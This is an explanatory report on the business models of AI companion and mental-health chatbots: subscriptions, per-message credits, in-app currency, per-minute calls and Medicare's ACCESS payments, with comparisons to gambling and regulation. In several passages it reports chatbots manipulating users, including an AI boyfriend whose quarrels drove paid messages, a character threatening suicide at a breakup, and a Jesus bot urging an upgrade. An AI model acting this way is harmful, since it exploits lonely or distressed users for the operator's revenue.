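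ChatGPT's free version gives users 10 messages every five hours on its default model before switching them to a weaker one. A user who later subscribed told Michigan Public, "You're stuck in the middle of something and then you couldn't continue." A person who reaches the limit while describing suicidal thoughts may get worse answers from the weaker model.

Free tiers also affect who subscribes. Suppose that 10% of an app's users are distressed, and that they are three times as likely to subscribe as everyone else because they talk more and reach the limits sooner. They would then make up 25% of subscribers. The real proportions are unknown, but Replika's own research found that its heavy users tended to be people in difficulty. A company with this mix of subscribers could lose a large share of its revenue if the distressed ones recovered and left, even if they were a small share of its users.

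### Character.AI's finances

Attachment did not make Character.AI profitable. The table combines figures from the chief executive's declaration, as Rijo and Bot Mutiny report them.

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Subscription revenue, August 2026 | $2.8 million |
| Advertising revenue, August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Computing, average for January–August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, average for January–August 2026 | $2.5 million |
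| Operating loss, as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Subscription revenue of $2.8 million a month implies about 280,000 subscribers at $9.99 each, or 2.3% of monthly users. The number would be higher if some subscribers paid a discounted price or if the revenue figure excluded app store commissions. For every subscriber, Character.AI spent about $25 on computing for 43 users. Ads brought in about 21 cents per free user, well below the 58 cents that the average user's computing cost. Heavy use was therefore a serious expense for the company, mainly because of people who paid nothing.

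This helps explain why Character.AI added ads and in-app purchases instead of relying on its flat fee. It could have limited free chatting much more strictly, but then fewer people would have formed the habit that led some of them to subscribe.

A safety measure restricting teenagers' chats did not visibly reduce Character.AI's subscription revenue. The company began limiting open-ended chats for users under 18 in October 2025 and eventually ended them. In August 2026, its subscription revenue reached $2.8 million, its highest recorded figure. The company credits marketing and other efforts, and revenue might have been even higher with teenagers on the app.

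Lawsuits and regulators also deterred investors, Rijo reports, and the company filed for bankruptcy on October 12. Its notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), warned that the platform would shut down if no buyer wanted to keep it running. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that a buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service is due to continue.

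The winning bid was about $2.70 for each of the 12 million monthly users, compared with a 2023 valuation of $50 for each of the 20 million users the company later claimed. Buyers now seem to value a free user's attachment much less, which should make it harder for companion companies to fund years of losses by promising growth. The bankruptcy also showed users that paying every month does not guarantee that a companion will still exist next year.

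### Rules on canceling

Laws on canceling are mostly designed for forgetful or frustrated customers. In the United States, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose the terms, get the customer's consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a stricter "click-to-cancel" rule that required canceling to be as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis, but the 2010 law was unaffected.

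Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides for regular reminders before a subscription renews, a simple way to cancel, and a new cooling-off period after a free trial ends or a long contract renews. The government postponed these provisions, and its 2025 timetable scheduled them for autumn 2026 at the earliest.

An EU directive requires online sellers to provide a clearly labeled withdrawal button from June 19, 2026. The button only covers the cooling-off period, usually 14 days, so it does little for someone who wants to cancel an AI companion subscription after a year. Some member states have gone further. Germany, for example, has required a cancellation button for subscriptions sold online since 2022.

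Einav and colleagues estimate that making customers choose every six months whether to renew would remove 45% of the extra revenue that companies earn from inattention. Reminders alone would probably achieve less, because the subscription continues if the customer ignores them. Neither measure would do much for users who are attached to a companion AI, because they already know about the subscription and would choose to renew, so companies whose revenue comes mostly from attachment would lose little from such rules.

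Easy cancellation could still help an attached person when they decide to leave. If it takes one click, they can act before their resolve fades, which may happen if they become lonely again while searching through menus or waiting for an email. A rule for companion apps could also keep the character out of the cancellation process, since some chatbots plead with users who try to leave.

The gyms that DellaVigna and Malmendier studied let members freeze their membership for up to three months a year, and monthly members paid nothing during that time. If a companion app had to keep a customer's character and its memories during a similar break, the person could try living without the character before deciding whether to give it up. Some would go back, and the saved character might make that more tempting. Few gym members used the freeze, but they may have had less need for it because they could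 quit and rejoin later without losing a companion.

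## Charging per message and selling in-app currency

A long conversation with a subscriber only adds to a company's costs, but when users pay per message, each message also brings in revenue. Apps that charge this way often include a daily allowance of free messages. When it runs out, the user has to wait until the next day or buy more, often with credits sold in bundles. When the credits run out, the app offers another bundle.

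Seewa AI also has a daily limit, but users get past it by subscribing. Someone who subscribes at the end of a bad night can talk the next night without paying again, while someone who buys credits may need to buy more on the next bad night.

With a free allowance, the company loses money on a user's first messages each day and profits from later ones. Suppose an app gives users 30 free messages a day and then charges 5 cents each, and a reply costs a tenth of a cent to compute, as in the earlier example. The company loses a tenth of a cent on each of the first 30 messages and makes 4.9 cents on each one after that, enough to cover 49 free ones. A woman who sends her usual 25 messages in a day pays nothing. If something in the conversation leads her to send 40 more, she owes $1.75 for the 35 over the limit. The company therefore gains most from prolonging the conversations of people who are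 near or past the limit and willing to pay.

Users may also spend credits on pictures, better replies or gifts for the character. These extras can raise spending without taking much of the user's time, so an app that relies on them has less need for long conversations, although longer conversations give it more chances to sell them.

### A quarrel that ended at a paywall

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots when they were about 18 to 25, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. One participant, a 23-year-old woman, used an app called BIMOBIMO that gave her a limited number of free messages each day. Her AI boyfriend sometimes got angry during arguments and blocked her, and she had to coax him back. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, and then she had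 to pay for more.

Her experience shows how a quarrel can lead to a sale, but not how often this happens or whether the company intended it. The boyfriend may have quarreled because many users enjoy drama, and the company may have set the limit only to control its computing costs. The combination would still bring in money. Training could also produce it without anyone planning it, if the company favored versions of the chatbot that led to more purchases.

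A paywall is especially effective during a quarrel because stopping then leaves the relationship damaged. A user who runs out of messages during small talk can easily wait until tomorrow, but one whose boyfriend has just blocked her has to either pay to end the quarrel or spend the night with it unresolved. Chen and Hiniker call designs like this "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships.

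Other participants described similar pressure without mentioning a charge. One woman's companion asked her over and over whether she really loved him and didn't believe her when she swore she did. On an app that charged per message, she would have paid for each reassurance. A character on Character.AI threatened suicide when another participant tried to break up with him.

But some participants felt they got good value. A 20-year-old man told his companion about relatives who didn't seem to understand his autism, and he considered the $40 he paid worthwhile because the conversations helped his mental health. The study also may not represent typical users. A few participants had already posted publicly about their relationships, and every participant chose which chats to share.

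### Coins, gems and card draws

Finding out how widely companion apps use in-app currency requires going through them screen by screen. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, did this in November 2025 with Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They chose these as the most widely used apps that focus on simulated relationships and let users customize their characters. In each app, a researcher followed a script of creating an account and a character, exploring the free features, buying a little currency, subscribing and then canceling. Two researchers independently marked the dark patterns in recordings of everything after sign-up.

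All five apps sold in-app currency as well as subscriptions. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users some currency the first time they opened the app each day. Linky put this reward on its subscription screen, so users collecting it also saw the plans. Linky also let users spend currency on random draws of cards, some rarer than others. Rauh and colleagues describe these draws as explicit gambling mechanisms.

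Some designs connected spending or frequent use to affection. Linky, Paradot and Replika gave the user's relationship with a character levels, and higher levels unlocked features such as more "intimacy". Replika's avatar reacted warmly when the user bought something for it. The researchers sometimes disagreed about whether a design was marketing or manipulation, such as when a character thanked the user for a purchase. A single thank-you seems harmless, but a lonely person who gets one after every purchase may start buying things to be thanked.

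In-app currency also makes prices harder to see. Suppose an app sells 550 gems for $4.99 and charges 40 gems for a picture. The picture costs about 36 cents, but the user has to do the division. If larger bundles are cheaper per gem, the price depends on which bundle the user bought, and free gems from daily rewards complicate the calculation further. After 13 pictures, the user has 30 gems left, too few for another. Rauh and colleagues call this "loose change" and note that it gives people a reason to stay with the app and keep spending.

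In-app currency also separates the purchase from the conversation. Users consider the dollar cost, if at all, when they buy the gems, which may be days before an emotional conversation. When a character later hints that it would love a present, the user only has to tap a button to send one. The audit also found an app that used a paid chat model by default when free ones were available, so a user who overlooked the setting would pay for replies without choosing to.

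The audit is good evidence that these designs are common among popular apps, but it provides little evidence of how they affect distressed users. The researchers acted as new users, spent only a short time in each app and did not pretend to be in distress. Because every app sold both currency and subscriptions, they also could not tell which source of revenue led to a particular design. Selling currency does not necessarily bring in much money either; in-app top-ups made up only about 5% of revenue at Talkie and its Chinese version in the first nine months of 2025.

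### How much gambling revenue comes from a few customers

Subscription plans usually limit what one person can spend, but credits may not. A company that sells credits could therefore come to depend on a few heavy spenders, some of them in distress. AI companion companies do not seem to have published figures that would show whether this happens, so the best available comparison is with gambling, where researchers have studied the same question for decades.

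The most detailed account data come from *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024). Seven large operators gave the researchers a year of records from 139,152 British online accounts. The researchers ranked customers by how much they had staked rather than lost, because some heavy gamblers end a year ahead. The top 1% supplied 37.4% of the operators' revenue, the top 5% supplied 66.9%, and the less active half supplied about 0.5%.

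Those records end in June 2019, and each covers a person's gambling with only one operator. Newer studies also find that a minority of gamblers account for most of the money. *Differences in online gambling expenditure* (Auer and Griffiths, 2026) covers 926,086 online players in six countries. The top 20% of players accounted for 79% of the money bet in the Netherlands and 95% in the United States. These shares of bets differ from shares of revenue because gamblers win back most of what they stake. Spending was lower in countries with stricter rules, though other differences between the countries could explain this.

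Bank records can show what someone spends across every gambling site they use. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reports that its researcher Kasra Ghaharian and two colleagues analyzed records from more than 243,000 British gamblers. Nearly a quarter lost enough to trigger new financial checks, and this group accounted for about 92% of the spending.

These figures don't measure the share of revenue that comes from people with a gambling problem, because account and bank records show how much someone spends but not whether it is hurting them. Forrest and McHale cite Australian research in which only 7% to 12% of gamblers who exceeded a proposed safe limit experienced harm. Spears (2026) reports in *A quarter would trigger the UK's gambling financial risk check, study finds* that about half of the people above the threshold in the bank study seemed to be spending in proportion to their income,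 though the article also promotes a casino website.

A systematic review, *Gambling consumption and harm*, describes a Finnish survey that asked people directly about gambling problems. People with a gambling problem made up 2.8% of gamblers but accounted for 18.8% of spending. Half of all spending came from the 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most. Of these top spenders, 29% had a gambling problem, about ten times the rate among all gamblers.

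Estimates from elsewhere can be much higher. An article on a campaign site, *Half Of Sports Betting Revenue Comes From Problem Gamblers*, takes its headline figure from a study in Connecticut. Sports betting may attract more people with gambling problems than lotteries do, so both results could be right for the gambling they cover. But only 10% of adults in Connecticut reported betting on sports, so the estimate is based on a small group.

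Surveys also depend on people remembering what they spent, which gamblers do badly. Forrest and McHale describe a study in which researchers asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost there in the past 30 days. Only 4.1% gave an answer within 10% of the figure in the site's records. The share of revenue from people with gambling problems is therefore quite uncertain, although it seems to be well above their share of customers.

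Looking only at the biggest spenders can also miss people badly affected by smaller losses. A study described by Clark for the University of California compared 18 US states that changed their online gambling policies with 14 that did not. One of its researchers, quoted by the campaign group Stop Predatory Gambling, said much of the spending came from wealthier "whales" but most gambling problems were probably among lower-income "minnows". The same could be true of companion apps, where someone who spends $60 a month on gems instead of food may be in more trouble than a rich customer who spends $500.

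### Spending and loot boxes in video games

Video games are closer than gambling to companion apps in what they sell, since players often buy in-app currency and usually cannot win money with it. Spending in games also seems concentrated, though less so than in gambling. PocketGamer.biz's *No gaming experience appeals to more than 26% of players globally* reports a June 2026 survey of more than 5,300 gamers by the consultancy Bain & Company. The top 20% of spenders accounted for 73% of spending, and the 20% who played most accounted for 59% of playing time.

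Meschik, Hammer and colleagues surveyed 2,308 Austrian students aged 10 to 19 about their in-game spending and symptoms of gaming and gambling disorders (*Heavy spenders in digital games*, 2026). Among paying students, 10% made over 60% of the purchases (Dolan, *Free-to-play video games carry heavy financial costs*, 2026). These heavy spenders were more likely to have symptoms of both disorders, whatever their family's economic background. The survey can't show whether spending contributed to the symptoms or the symptoms led to spending, and symptoms on a questionnaire are not a diagnosis.

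Linky's card draws work much like loot boxes, purchases whose contents the player learns only after paying. Some studies have proposed that loot boxes lead players toward gambling, but *Internet Gaming Disorder, Problem Gambling Symptoms and Mental Health in Spanish Adolescents* (2026) found no significant association between opening them and gambling symptoms after adjusting for other factors. Adolescents who made in-game purchases, however, had 1.74 times the rate of gambling symptoms.

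The Spanish result doesn't rule out harm from loot boxes, because the survey recorded only whether participants had opened any. Someone who had opened one free box counted the same as someone who had paid for hundreds. The result does suggest that regulators should look at in-app purchases generally, since an app without card draws might still attract spending from people prone to gambling problems.

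### What is known about companion apps

OpenCharacter's developer told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the average user spends 30 minutes a day on the platform and the top 1% spend three to four hours. By those figures, the top 1% account for 6% to 8% of all time spent on the platform, far below the 37.4% of revenue that the top 1% of British gamblers supplied. One reason is that a user can spend at most 24 hours a day on the platform, while a gambler can bet almost any amount.

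Revenue would be more concentrated than time spent on the app if some of that time were free. With a free hour each day, an average user would pay nothing and someone in the top 1% would pay for two or three hours. Bain's survey found that spending on video games was also more concentrated than playing time. Still, one developer's recollection about one platform is weak evidence, and he did not say how distressed his heaviest users were.

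Charging per message could also increase the share of revenue that comes from distressed users. In the earlier subscription example, the distressed 10% of users supplied 25% of the revenue. If the app charged per message instead, and each distressed customer bought three times as many messages as other customers, that share would rise to half. The company could then lose much more revenue if these users recovered, even though the number of paying customers was the same.

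The share of spending that comes from distressed or dependent users is unknown. The Bureau reports that a 2025 survey by the Autonomy Institute, a British research organization, found that 17% of people aged 18 to 24 in the UK had felt dependent on an AI companion, but that figure does not show how much they paid. Companies could work out the share from their own records by comparing what people spend with signs of crisis or dependence in their messages. Outside researchers would need to check the method, since a company that looked only for explicit mentions of suicide would miss most distress.

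### Where the comparison with gambling fails

Gamblers commonly keep betting in the hope of winning back their losses. Companion app users can't win back their money, because the app never pays out. But they can try to win back a companion's affection by sending more messages, as the woman with the BIMOBIMO boyfriend did, and this may well work.

People also spend money more slowly on messages than on bets, because they have to read and type, while online slot machines allow dozens of bets a minute. Even so, at 5 cents a message and one message a minute, a person who talks for three to four hours a day would spend $9 to $12 daily, or roughly $3,300 to $4,400 a year. Forrest and McHale estimate that a typical gambler in their top 1% lost a few thousand pounds in a year. Pictures, gifts and card draws could push a chatbot user's spending higher, because buying them isn't slowed by typing.

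Talking to a chatbot may also help a distressed person, since companion chatbots seem to reduce loneliness in short experiments. A rule that only made heavy users spend less could therefore take away useful support, especially from people with nobody else to talk to. Cutting off a conversation could also put a distressed person in danger, which is rarely a concern when gambling regulators stop someone from placing another bet.

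The most important difference between a gambling operator and a chatbot company is what each knows about the customer. A gambling operator has to infer trouble from deposits, losses and betting at night, whereas a chatbot company may have the person's own account of their debts, their drinking or their wish to die. The chatbot company could use this information to stop charging at the right moment, or to offer more messages when the person is least able to refuse.

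### When a visible price helps

Charging per message gives people a reason to stop that a flat fee does not. Someone who thinks one more reply is worth 2 cents will send a message if it is free but stop if it costs 5 cents. Paying per message can also be cheaper for people who need a chatbot only briefly. At 5 cents a message, a person who sends 100 messages after a breakup and then loses interest would pay $5 and have nothing to cancel, whereas they might still be paying for a $9.99 subscription months later.

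Gambling research offers some indirect support for making spending visible. Forrest and McHale cite a study that tried to separate the effects of online gambling from the kinds of people who choose it. The study concluded that gambling online was safer than gambling in person, possibly because online players could more easily track their spending and set limits. Forrest and McHale stress that the issue remains controversial, and the study did not test whether showing people a price would make them talk less to a chatbot.

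The same price that gives the user a reason to stop gives the company a reason to keep them messaging. In the example of 40 messages at 1 a.m., a price of 5 cents per message earns the company $1.96 after computing costs. At 1 cent it would earn 36 cents, and at a tenth of a cent it would only break even, but a price that low would hardly restrain anyone. The company can also influence how much the next message seems worth. A reply that accepts the user's "good night" makes another message less valuable to them, while a reply that accuses them of not caring could make them willing to pay much more than 5 cents.

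A visible price therefore seems most useful for people who are bored or absentminded and least useful for people who feel they cannot leave. It can also do harm, because someone in a crisis might stop describing it when their credits run out, or might not mention it at all to save money. That would violate the standard that a chatbot should not sell to a person in crisis, even if the app displayed its prices clearly.

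A company that wanted its prices to restrain use would charge in ordinary money, show the price beside the send button and keep a running total on the screen. It might also ask people before a conversation begins, when they are probably calmer, how much they want to spend. Charging in an in-app currency such as gems weakens this restraint, which would be the best argument for charging per message, but keeps the company's incentive to prolong conversations.

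### Laws on pressure to buy

Washington State's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires chatbot operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. These include soliciting gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", and simulating loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave. The governor signed the bill on March 24, 2026, according to BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Individuals will be able to sue over violations, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

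The clause on purchases clearly covers a character who tells a 15-year-old that he will break up with her unless she buys him a gift. Its coverage of a quarrel like the one on BIMOBIMO is less clear, because the boyfriend may never have mentioned money and the app could present its paywall in neutral language. But the law lists techniques only as examples, so a court might decide that provoking quarrels is another way to prolong an emotional relationship.

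The restrictions apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. They would not have protected the 23-year-old in Chen and Hiniker's study. The knowledge requirement may also give operators a reason not to find out how old their users are. Many of the platforms the Bureau reviewed asked for little more than a ticked box as proof of age.

Oregon also restricts manipulative engagement techniques. California's companion chatbot law has no equally strong restrictions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), but it does require operators to remind users they know are minors to take breaks.

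General consumer law can protect adults in some cases. Chen and Hiniker describe the US Federal Trade Commission's action against Match Group, a dating company that used notices about supposed admirers to sell subscriptions. The company is now under a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures. Companion apps are a harder case because their users usually know that the admirer is artificial. But if a character claims that the relationship will end without a purchase when the app would let it continue, that claim is false, just as a notice about a nonexistent admirer is.

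An Ada Lovelace Institute policy specialist told the Bureau that manipulative or addictive chatbot design is not in itself illegal under Britain's Online Safety Act. The Autonomy Institute wants regulators to ban features that make money from dependence, including paid "relationship upgrades" and scarcity tactics. A ban on scarcity tactics would need careful wording, because a daily message limit can pressure people to pay but can also control a small company's costs or encourage people to take a break.

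The European Union's AI Act prohibits some "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Rauh and colleagues ask whether the dark patterns they found would qualify. The word "purposefully" could exclude cases where a chatbot learned through training to start quarrels that led to purchases and nobody at the company had asked for them. The researchers think existing consumer law could already cover some manipulative selling. They also want the EU to use its proposed Digital Fairness Act to add generative AI services, including companions, to its list of unfair terms and practices.

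A rule on in-app currency could require apps to show a price in ordinary money beside everything they sell for coins or gems, and to let people buy the exact amount they need. In the earlier example, the user would see that a picture cost 36 cents and could buy one without being left with gems they couldn't use. Regulators could check compliance by trying to buy something in the app, without having to determine anyone's purpose or read private conversations.

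## Charging by the minute or session, and payment by insurers or employers

Charging per minute and charging per session are both ways of selling time, but they reward different behavior. Suppose a recently widowed man calls an AI counselor and says everything he wanted to say in 20 minutes. The table shows what he pays at $1.99 a minute, a real price for AI video calls, and at a made-up price of $50 a session.

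| Way of charging | One 20-minute call | One 50-minute call | Two 20-minute calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.99 per minute | $39.80 | $99.50 | $79.60 |
| $50 per session | $50 | $50 | $100 |

A company that charges $1.99 a minute earns another $59.70 if its counselor keeps a distressed user on the line for an extra half hour. A company that charges $50 a session earns nothing from that half hour but earns another $50 if the user calls again the next day, so it has reason to end the call promptly and leave something unresolved.

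Human therapists charge per session too, but their hours are limited. A therapist with a waiting list loses little when a patient recovers, because someone else takes the appointment. A chatbot can talk to all its customers at once, so the company has no waiting list and loses income whenever someone stops using it.

### An AI Jesus at $1.99 a minute

The California company Just Like Me sells video calls with an AI-generated Jesus for $1.99 a minute, or 45 minutes a month for $49.99, according to The Journal's *From ‘BuddhaBot’ to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus*. Its prices seem to vary. A reporter for ChurchLeaders' *What If People Treat ‘Jesus AI’ Like the Real Jesus?* signed up for a three-day free trial of a $39.95-a-month plan, but the company still charged $24.75 for a 24-minute call, or about $1.03 a minute.

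At $1.99 a minute, an hour with the AI Jesus costs $119.40, compared with about $3 for the earlier text chatbot that charged 5 cents a message. The AI Jesus can cost more than some human therapists earn for the same amount of time. In a job listing on Zero G Talent, Slingshot AI, a chatbot developer, offered therapists $50 to $75 for a 50-minute session, though a patient or insurer might pay more than the therapist receives.

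Just Like Me markets the calls partly to people in distress. On its website, the company suggests talking to the AI Jesus for emotional support or to deal with anxiety, ChurchLeaders reports. It also offers "Bella", a life coach with a doctor-like avatar, according to Baptist News Global. Its chief executive, Chris Breed, told the Associated Press that users feel "a little accountable to the AI" and form an attachment to it. A believer who feels accountable to Jesus may find it hard to end a call with the AI version.

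None of these reports describes the avatar trying to prolong a call, but the Associated Press noticed that it paused before answering a question. A five-second pause costs the caller 17 cents at the full rate. The delay is probably technical, but a company that charges by the minute has less reason to fix it.

Under the monthly package, however, the company does better when people use less of their allowance, as the gyms did when members rarely went. A subscriber who uses all 45 minutes pays $1.11 a minute, while one who uses only 10 pays about $5 a minute.

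Another app, Text With Jesus, sells a premium version. Graham Martin, an atheist podcaster who tried it, was alarmed when its Jesus chatbot encouraged him to upgrade. A believer in crisis might take that suggestion as religious guidance.

### Telephone lines with a spending limit

Premium-rate telephone lines are the closest precedent. They sell information or entertainment and add the charge to the caller's phone bill, as Ofcom's *Approval of the PhonepayPlus Code of Practice (thirteenth Edition)* explains. British rules required live chat and sexual entertainment lines to cut off a call once it reached a set cost. In 2015 the limit rose from £30 to £45, according to the telecoms blog Plumcom (2015). Providers also had to tell callers clearly when they had spent £15 and get them to opt in to continue.

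The same revision updated a rule against taking advantage of vulnerable customers. It also required providers to hold any qualifications or licenses legally needed for their service. That rule would be useful for AI life coaches that look like doctors.

A similar limit of $60 would end a $1.99-a-minute call after about 30 minutes, with a warning after 10. The provider would still earn more by prolonging the call up to that point. The caller could dial again, but would have to decide to. The rule would be easy to enforce because nobody would need to judge whether the caller was distressed.

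But the cutoff ended the conversation along with the charge, which would be a much worse flaw in a service that people call in a crisis.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has since replaced the industry code with the Regulation of Premium Rate Services Order 2024, keeping most of the code's key principles. The draft order in Ofcom's *Annex 5 PRS Order* includes an article on notifying customers of charges for virtual chat services. An AI company that takes card payments on its own website probably falls outside these rules, even if it sells much the same service as a chat line.

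### EVA AI's therapist

EVA AI sells romance with AI characters and now proposes to sell or arrange therapy for the effects of those relationships. Users spend an in-app currency called neurons, and reading one romantic message costs two neurons, according to Markus Brinsa, who writes the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly. In August 2026 the company was advertising for a licensed "AI Companionship Therapist" at $200 a session, and prospective clients could join a waitlist on the same page. By the end of the month, EVA AI had not announced a hire.

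The company supports the idea with a survey of 1,000 adults who have AI partners, described in TechRadar's *When AI dating goes wrong* (2026). Of the respondents, 72% wished that some therapists specialized in AI relationships, and 68% said an argument with their AI affected the rest of their day. Brinsa points out that the company has not published the survey's methods, so these figures deserve little weight, though the distress can be real even if the percentages are wrong.

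The advertisement does not explain who would pay the $200. If clients pay, an attached user could spend money on the relationship and then on therapy for it. If EVA AI pays, one session would cost the company more than three times the $60 lifetime value assumed earlier for a subscriber. The company would then lose money on almost everyone except its biggest spenders, unless the therapy brought it publicity or protected it from lawsuits. A free service therefore seems unlikely to reach many users.

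The therapist would also have a conflict of interest. A client might need to delete the app for their own welfare, and EVA AI would then lose a customer. Jaime Bronstein, a psychotherapist who is the company's current relationship expert, told TechRadar that users' jealousy of other people who talk to their AI character is "a very positive thing" because it gives them something to work through. She also said that anyone in an AI relationship should take it seriously. This may be good advice for some people, but it also suits EVA AI, and a client can't know whether an independent therapist would agree.

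Bronstein defended the product but also warned that treating an AI relationship as a game could be dangerous. She thinks humans should keep providing therapy for now.

Brinsa proposes two tests of independence: whether the therapist can recommend that a client leave the platform, and whether problems that recur in therapy can force changes to the product. He also notes that the advertisement does not mention clinical records, crisis procedures or referrals to outside care. According to the advertisement, applicants need no experience with AI because EVA AI will teach the therapist about the field, so the therapist might learn about the product's risks mainly from the company that profits from it.

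Under a more independent scheme, EVA AI would pay an outside clinic a fixed annual sum. The clinic would choose and train the therapists, keep the records and continue treating clients who deleted the app. It could publish recurring problems without identifying anyone, so that EVA AI could not quietly ignore them. The contract would have to last long enough that the company could not immediately punish the clinic for sending customers away.

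The clinic would still need to avoid rewarding therapists for unnecessary sessions. Slingshot AI's job listing sets four sessions per patient engagement, which limits a therapist's pay to $300 per engagement. A limit like this removes most of the reward for keeping a client coming back, but four sessions may be too few for someone severely dependent.

### Employers and insurers

When an employer or insurer pays for a mental health chatbot, the user's attachment no longer directly brings in money. If an employer pays $2 a month for each of its 1,000 workers, the chatbot company receives $24,000 a year however much they use it, and the employer decides whether to renew. But the employer will want evidence that the chatbot is worth buying, and the number of workers who use it is easy to report. If renewal depends on that number, the company again has a reason to keep workers coming back. A contract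 that pays for each active user rewards this even more directly.

An insurer can also save money if the chatbot reduces medical bills. A study cited in CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* found that Americans with major depression had average direct medical costs of $8,814 a year, compared with $6,072 for people without it. Depression probably does not cause the whole difference of $2,742, but preventing even a tenth of it would pay for most chatbots. But an insurer also saves money if patients use the chatbot instead of seeing a therapist, even if they get no better, and the two kinds of saving could look identical in one year's accounts.

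Payment for doctors involves a similar choice. Doctors paid per visit earn more from another appointment even if the patient does not need it, while doctors paid a fixed annual amount per patient earn nothing extra and may provide too few appointments. Fixed payments also reward choosing healthier patients. Payers can reduce this incentive through risk adjustment, which means paying more for patients who are likely to need more care, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Risk Adjustment in Value-based Payment Models for Primary Care (Position Paper)*. But the State of Oregon warns that adjusting only for age and gender may not account for patients with complex medical and social problems.

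Changing how doctors earn money does not necessarily improve mental health care. Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, has encouraged doctors and hospitals to form accountable care organizations, networks that are responsible for all of a group of patients' care. A study reported by Medical Xpress (2023) found that these networks did not appear to improve treatment for depression or anxiety. This is weak evidence about fixed payments, though, because Medicare rewards the networks for overall savings while still largely paying for each service.

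### Medicare's payment for results

Medicare is now testing payment for measured improvement. On July 5, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a ten-year experiment called ACCESS. It pays companies to use technology to manage chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. The companies can use chatbots and other software, but a physician must oversee the care. ACCESS attracted more than 150 companies before it began, according to Rebernik in *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services to Launch Landmark ACCESS Program*.

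CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the maximum payment for treating depression and anxiety at $180 per patient for the first year and $90 for each later year. Medicare pays 80% of this, or $144 in the first year, and the patient owes the rest unless the company waives it. Medicare pays $12 a month for the first six months and withholds the remaining $72 until it has assessed the results.

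To count as a success, a patient who starts with a score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, must lower that score by at least 5 points. A patient who starts with at least 10 on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, must lower it by at least 4 points. If either score starts below 10, it must end below 10. For example, a patient who starts with 16 for depression and 8 for anxiety counts as a success only if the depression score falls to 11 or lower and the anxiety score ends below 10.

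The company receives the full payment if at least half of its patients meet all their targets. If fewer do, the payment falls in proportion, but never by more than half. The table shows the resulting payments for a company with 1,000 first-year patients, excluding what the patients owe.

| Patients who meet their targets | Medicare pays | Gain from one more success |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $72,000 | $0 |
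| 400 | $115,200 | $288 |
| 500 | $144,000 | $0 |
| 800 | $144,000 | $0 |

Between 250 and 500 successes, each additional patient who improves enough earns the company $288, twice Medicare's full payment for one person. Beyond 500, helping another patient earns nothing extra. A company with very poor results also gains little from a small improvement, although CMS can remove it from the program. CMS plans to raise the threshold in later years, which would extend the reward to more patients.

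ACCESS still rewards recovery more directly than the consumer payment methods do. A companion app may lose a subscriber who recovers, while a company paid through ACCESS can earn up to $90 a year for keeping that person well.

This payment model rewards companies for keeping patients enrolled, but not for long conversations. A patient who feels better after three months and stops responding counts as a failure, because the company cannot submit a final score until about six months after enrollment. The company therefore has reason to send reminders to patients who no longer need its help. CMS does not require frequent contact, so an occasional check-in may be enough.

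### Which patients are worth treating

The ACCESS experiment largely leaves out the most distressed people. CMS excludes anyone with suicidal thoughts, bipolar I disorder, a psychotic disorder or a severe eating disorder from the depression and anxiety program. Companies can propose further exclusions, but they cannot refuse everyone with depression or everyone with anxiety. Some exclusions are sensible, because an app may be a dangerous substitute for a psychiatrist. But because of the exclusions, ACCESS cannot show whether payment for results would make chatbots safer for people in crisis.

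CMS tries to discourage companies from avoiding eligible patients with severe symptoms by measuring each patient against their own starting score. A person who starts at 20 on the PHQ-9 needs to improve by a quarter, while someone who starts at 10 needs to improve by half, so a high starting score does not necessarily make a patient less attractive to companies. Companies may still prefer to avoid people whose depression has lasted for decades, who have unstable housing or who seem unlikely to answer questionnaires, because CMS pays the same maximum for them as for other patients. CMS does limit companies' reasons for removing patients after enrollment, and it plans to publish risk-adjusted results.

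The rules on outside care may create a more serious problem. CMS can reduce a company's payment if more than 10% of its patients start certain services elsewhere for the same condition. The original list for depression and anxiety included individual psychotherapy. CMS later removed it but added psychiatric diagnostic evaluations, which are often a patient's first appointment with a psychiatrist. For the company with 1,000 patients, each patient beyond the first 100 who receives a listed service reduces Medicare's payment by $160, which is more than the $144 Medicare pays for that patient. The total reduction is limited to a quarter of the payment.

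CMS does not add the penalty to a larger reduction for poor results, and it requires companies to refer patients who need more than the companies can provide. But a company with good results could lose money by sending someone to a psychiatrist. The penalty therefore discourages companies from pointing people toward human help, which is part of safe behavior.

### The temptation to provide too little

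A payment of $180 a year would cover only two or three therapy sessions at the pay Slingshot AI offered. If a chatbot reply costs a tenth of a cent to compute, as assumed earlier, giving a patient 50 replies a day would cost about $18 a year. The company therefore has a much stronger reason to ration therapists than chatbot conversations.

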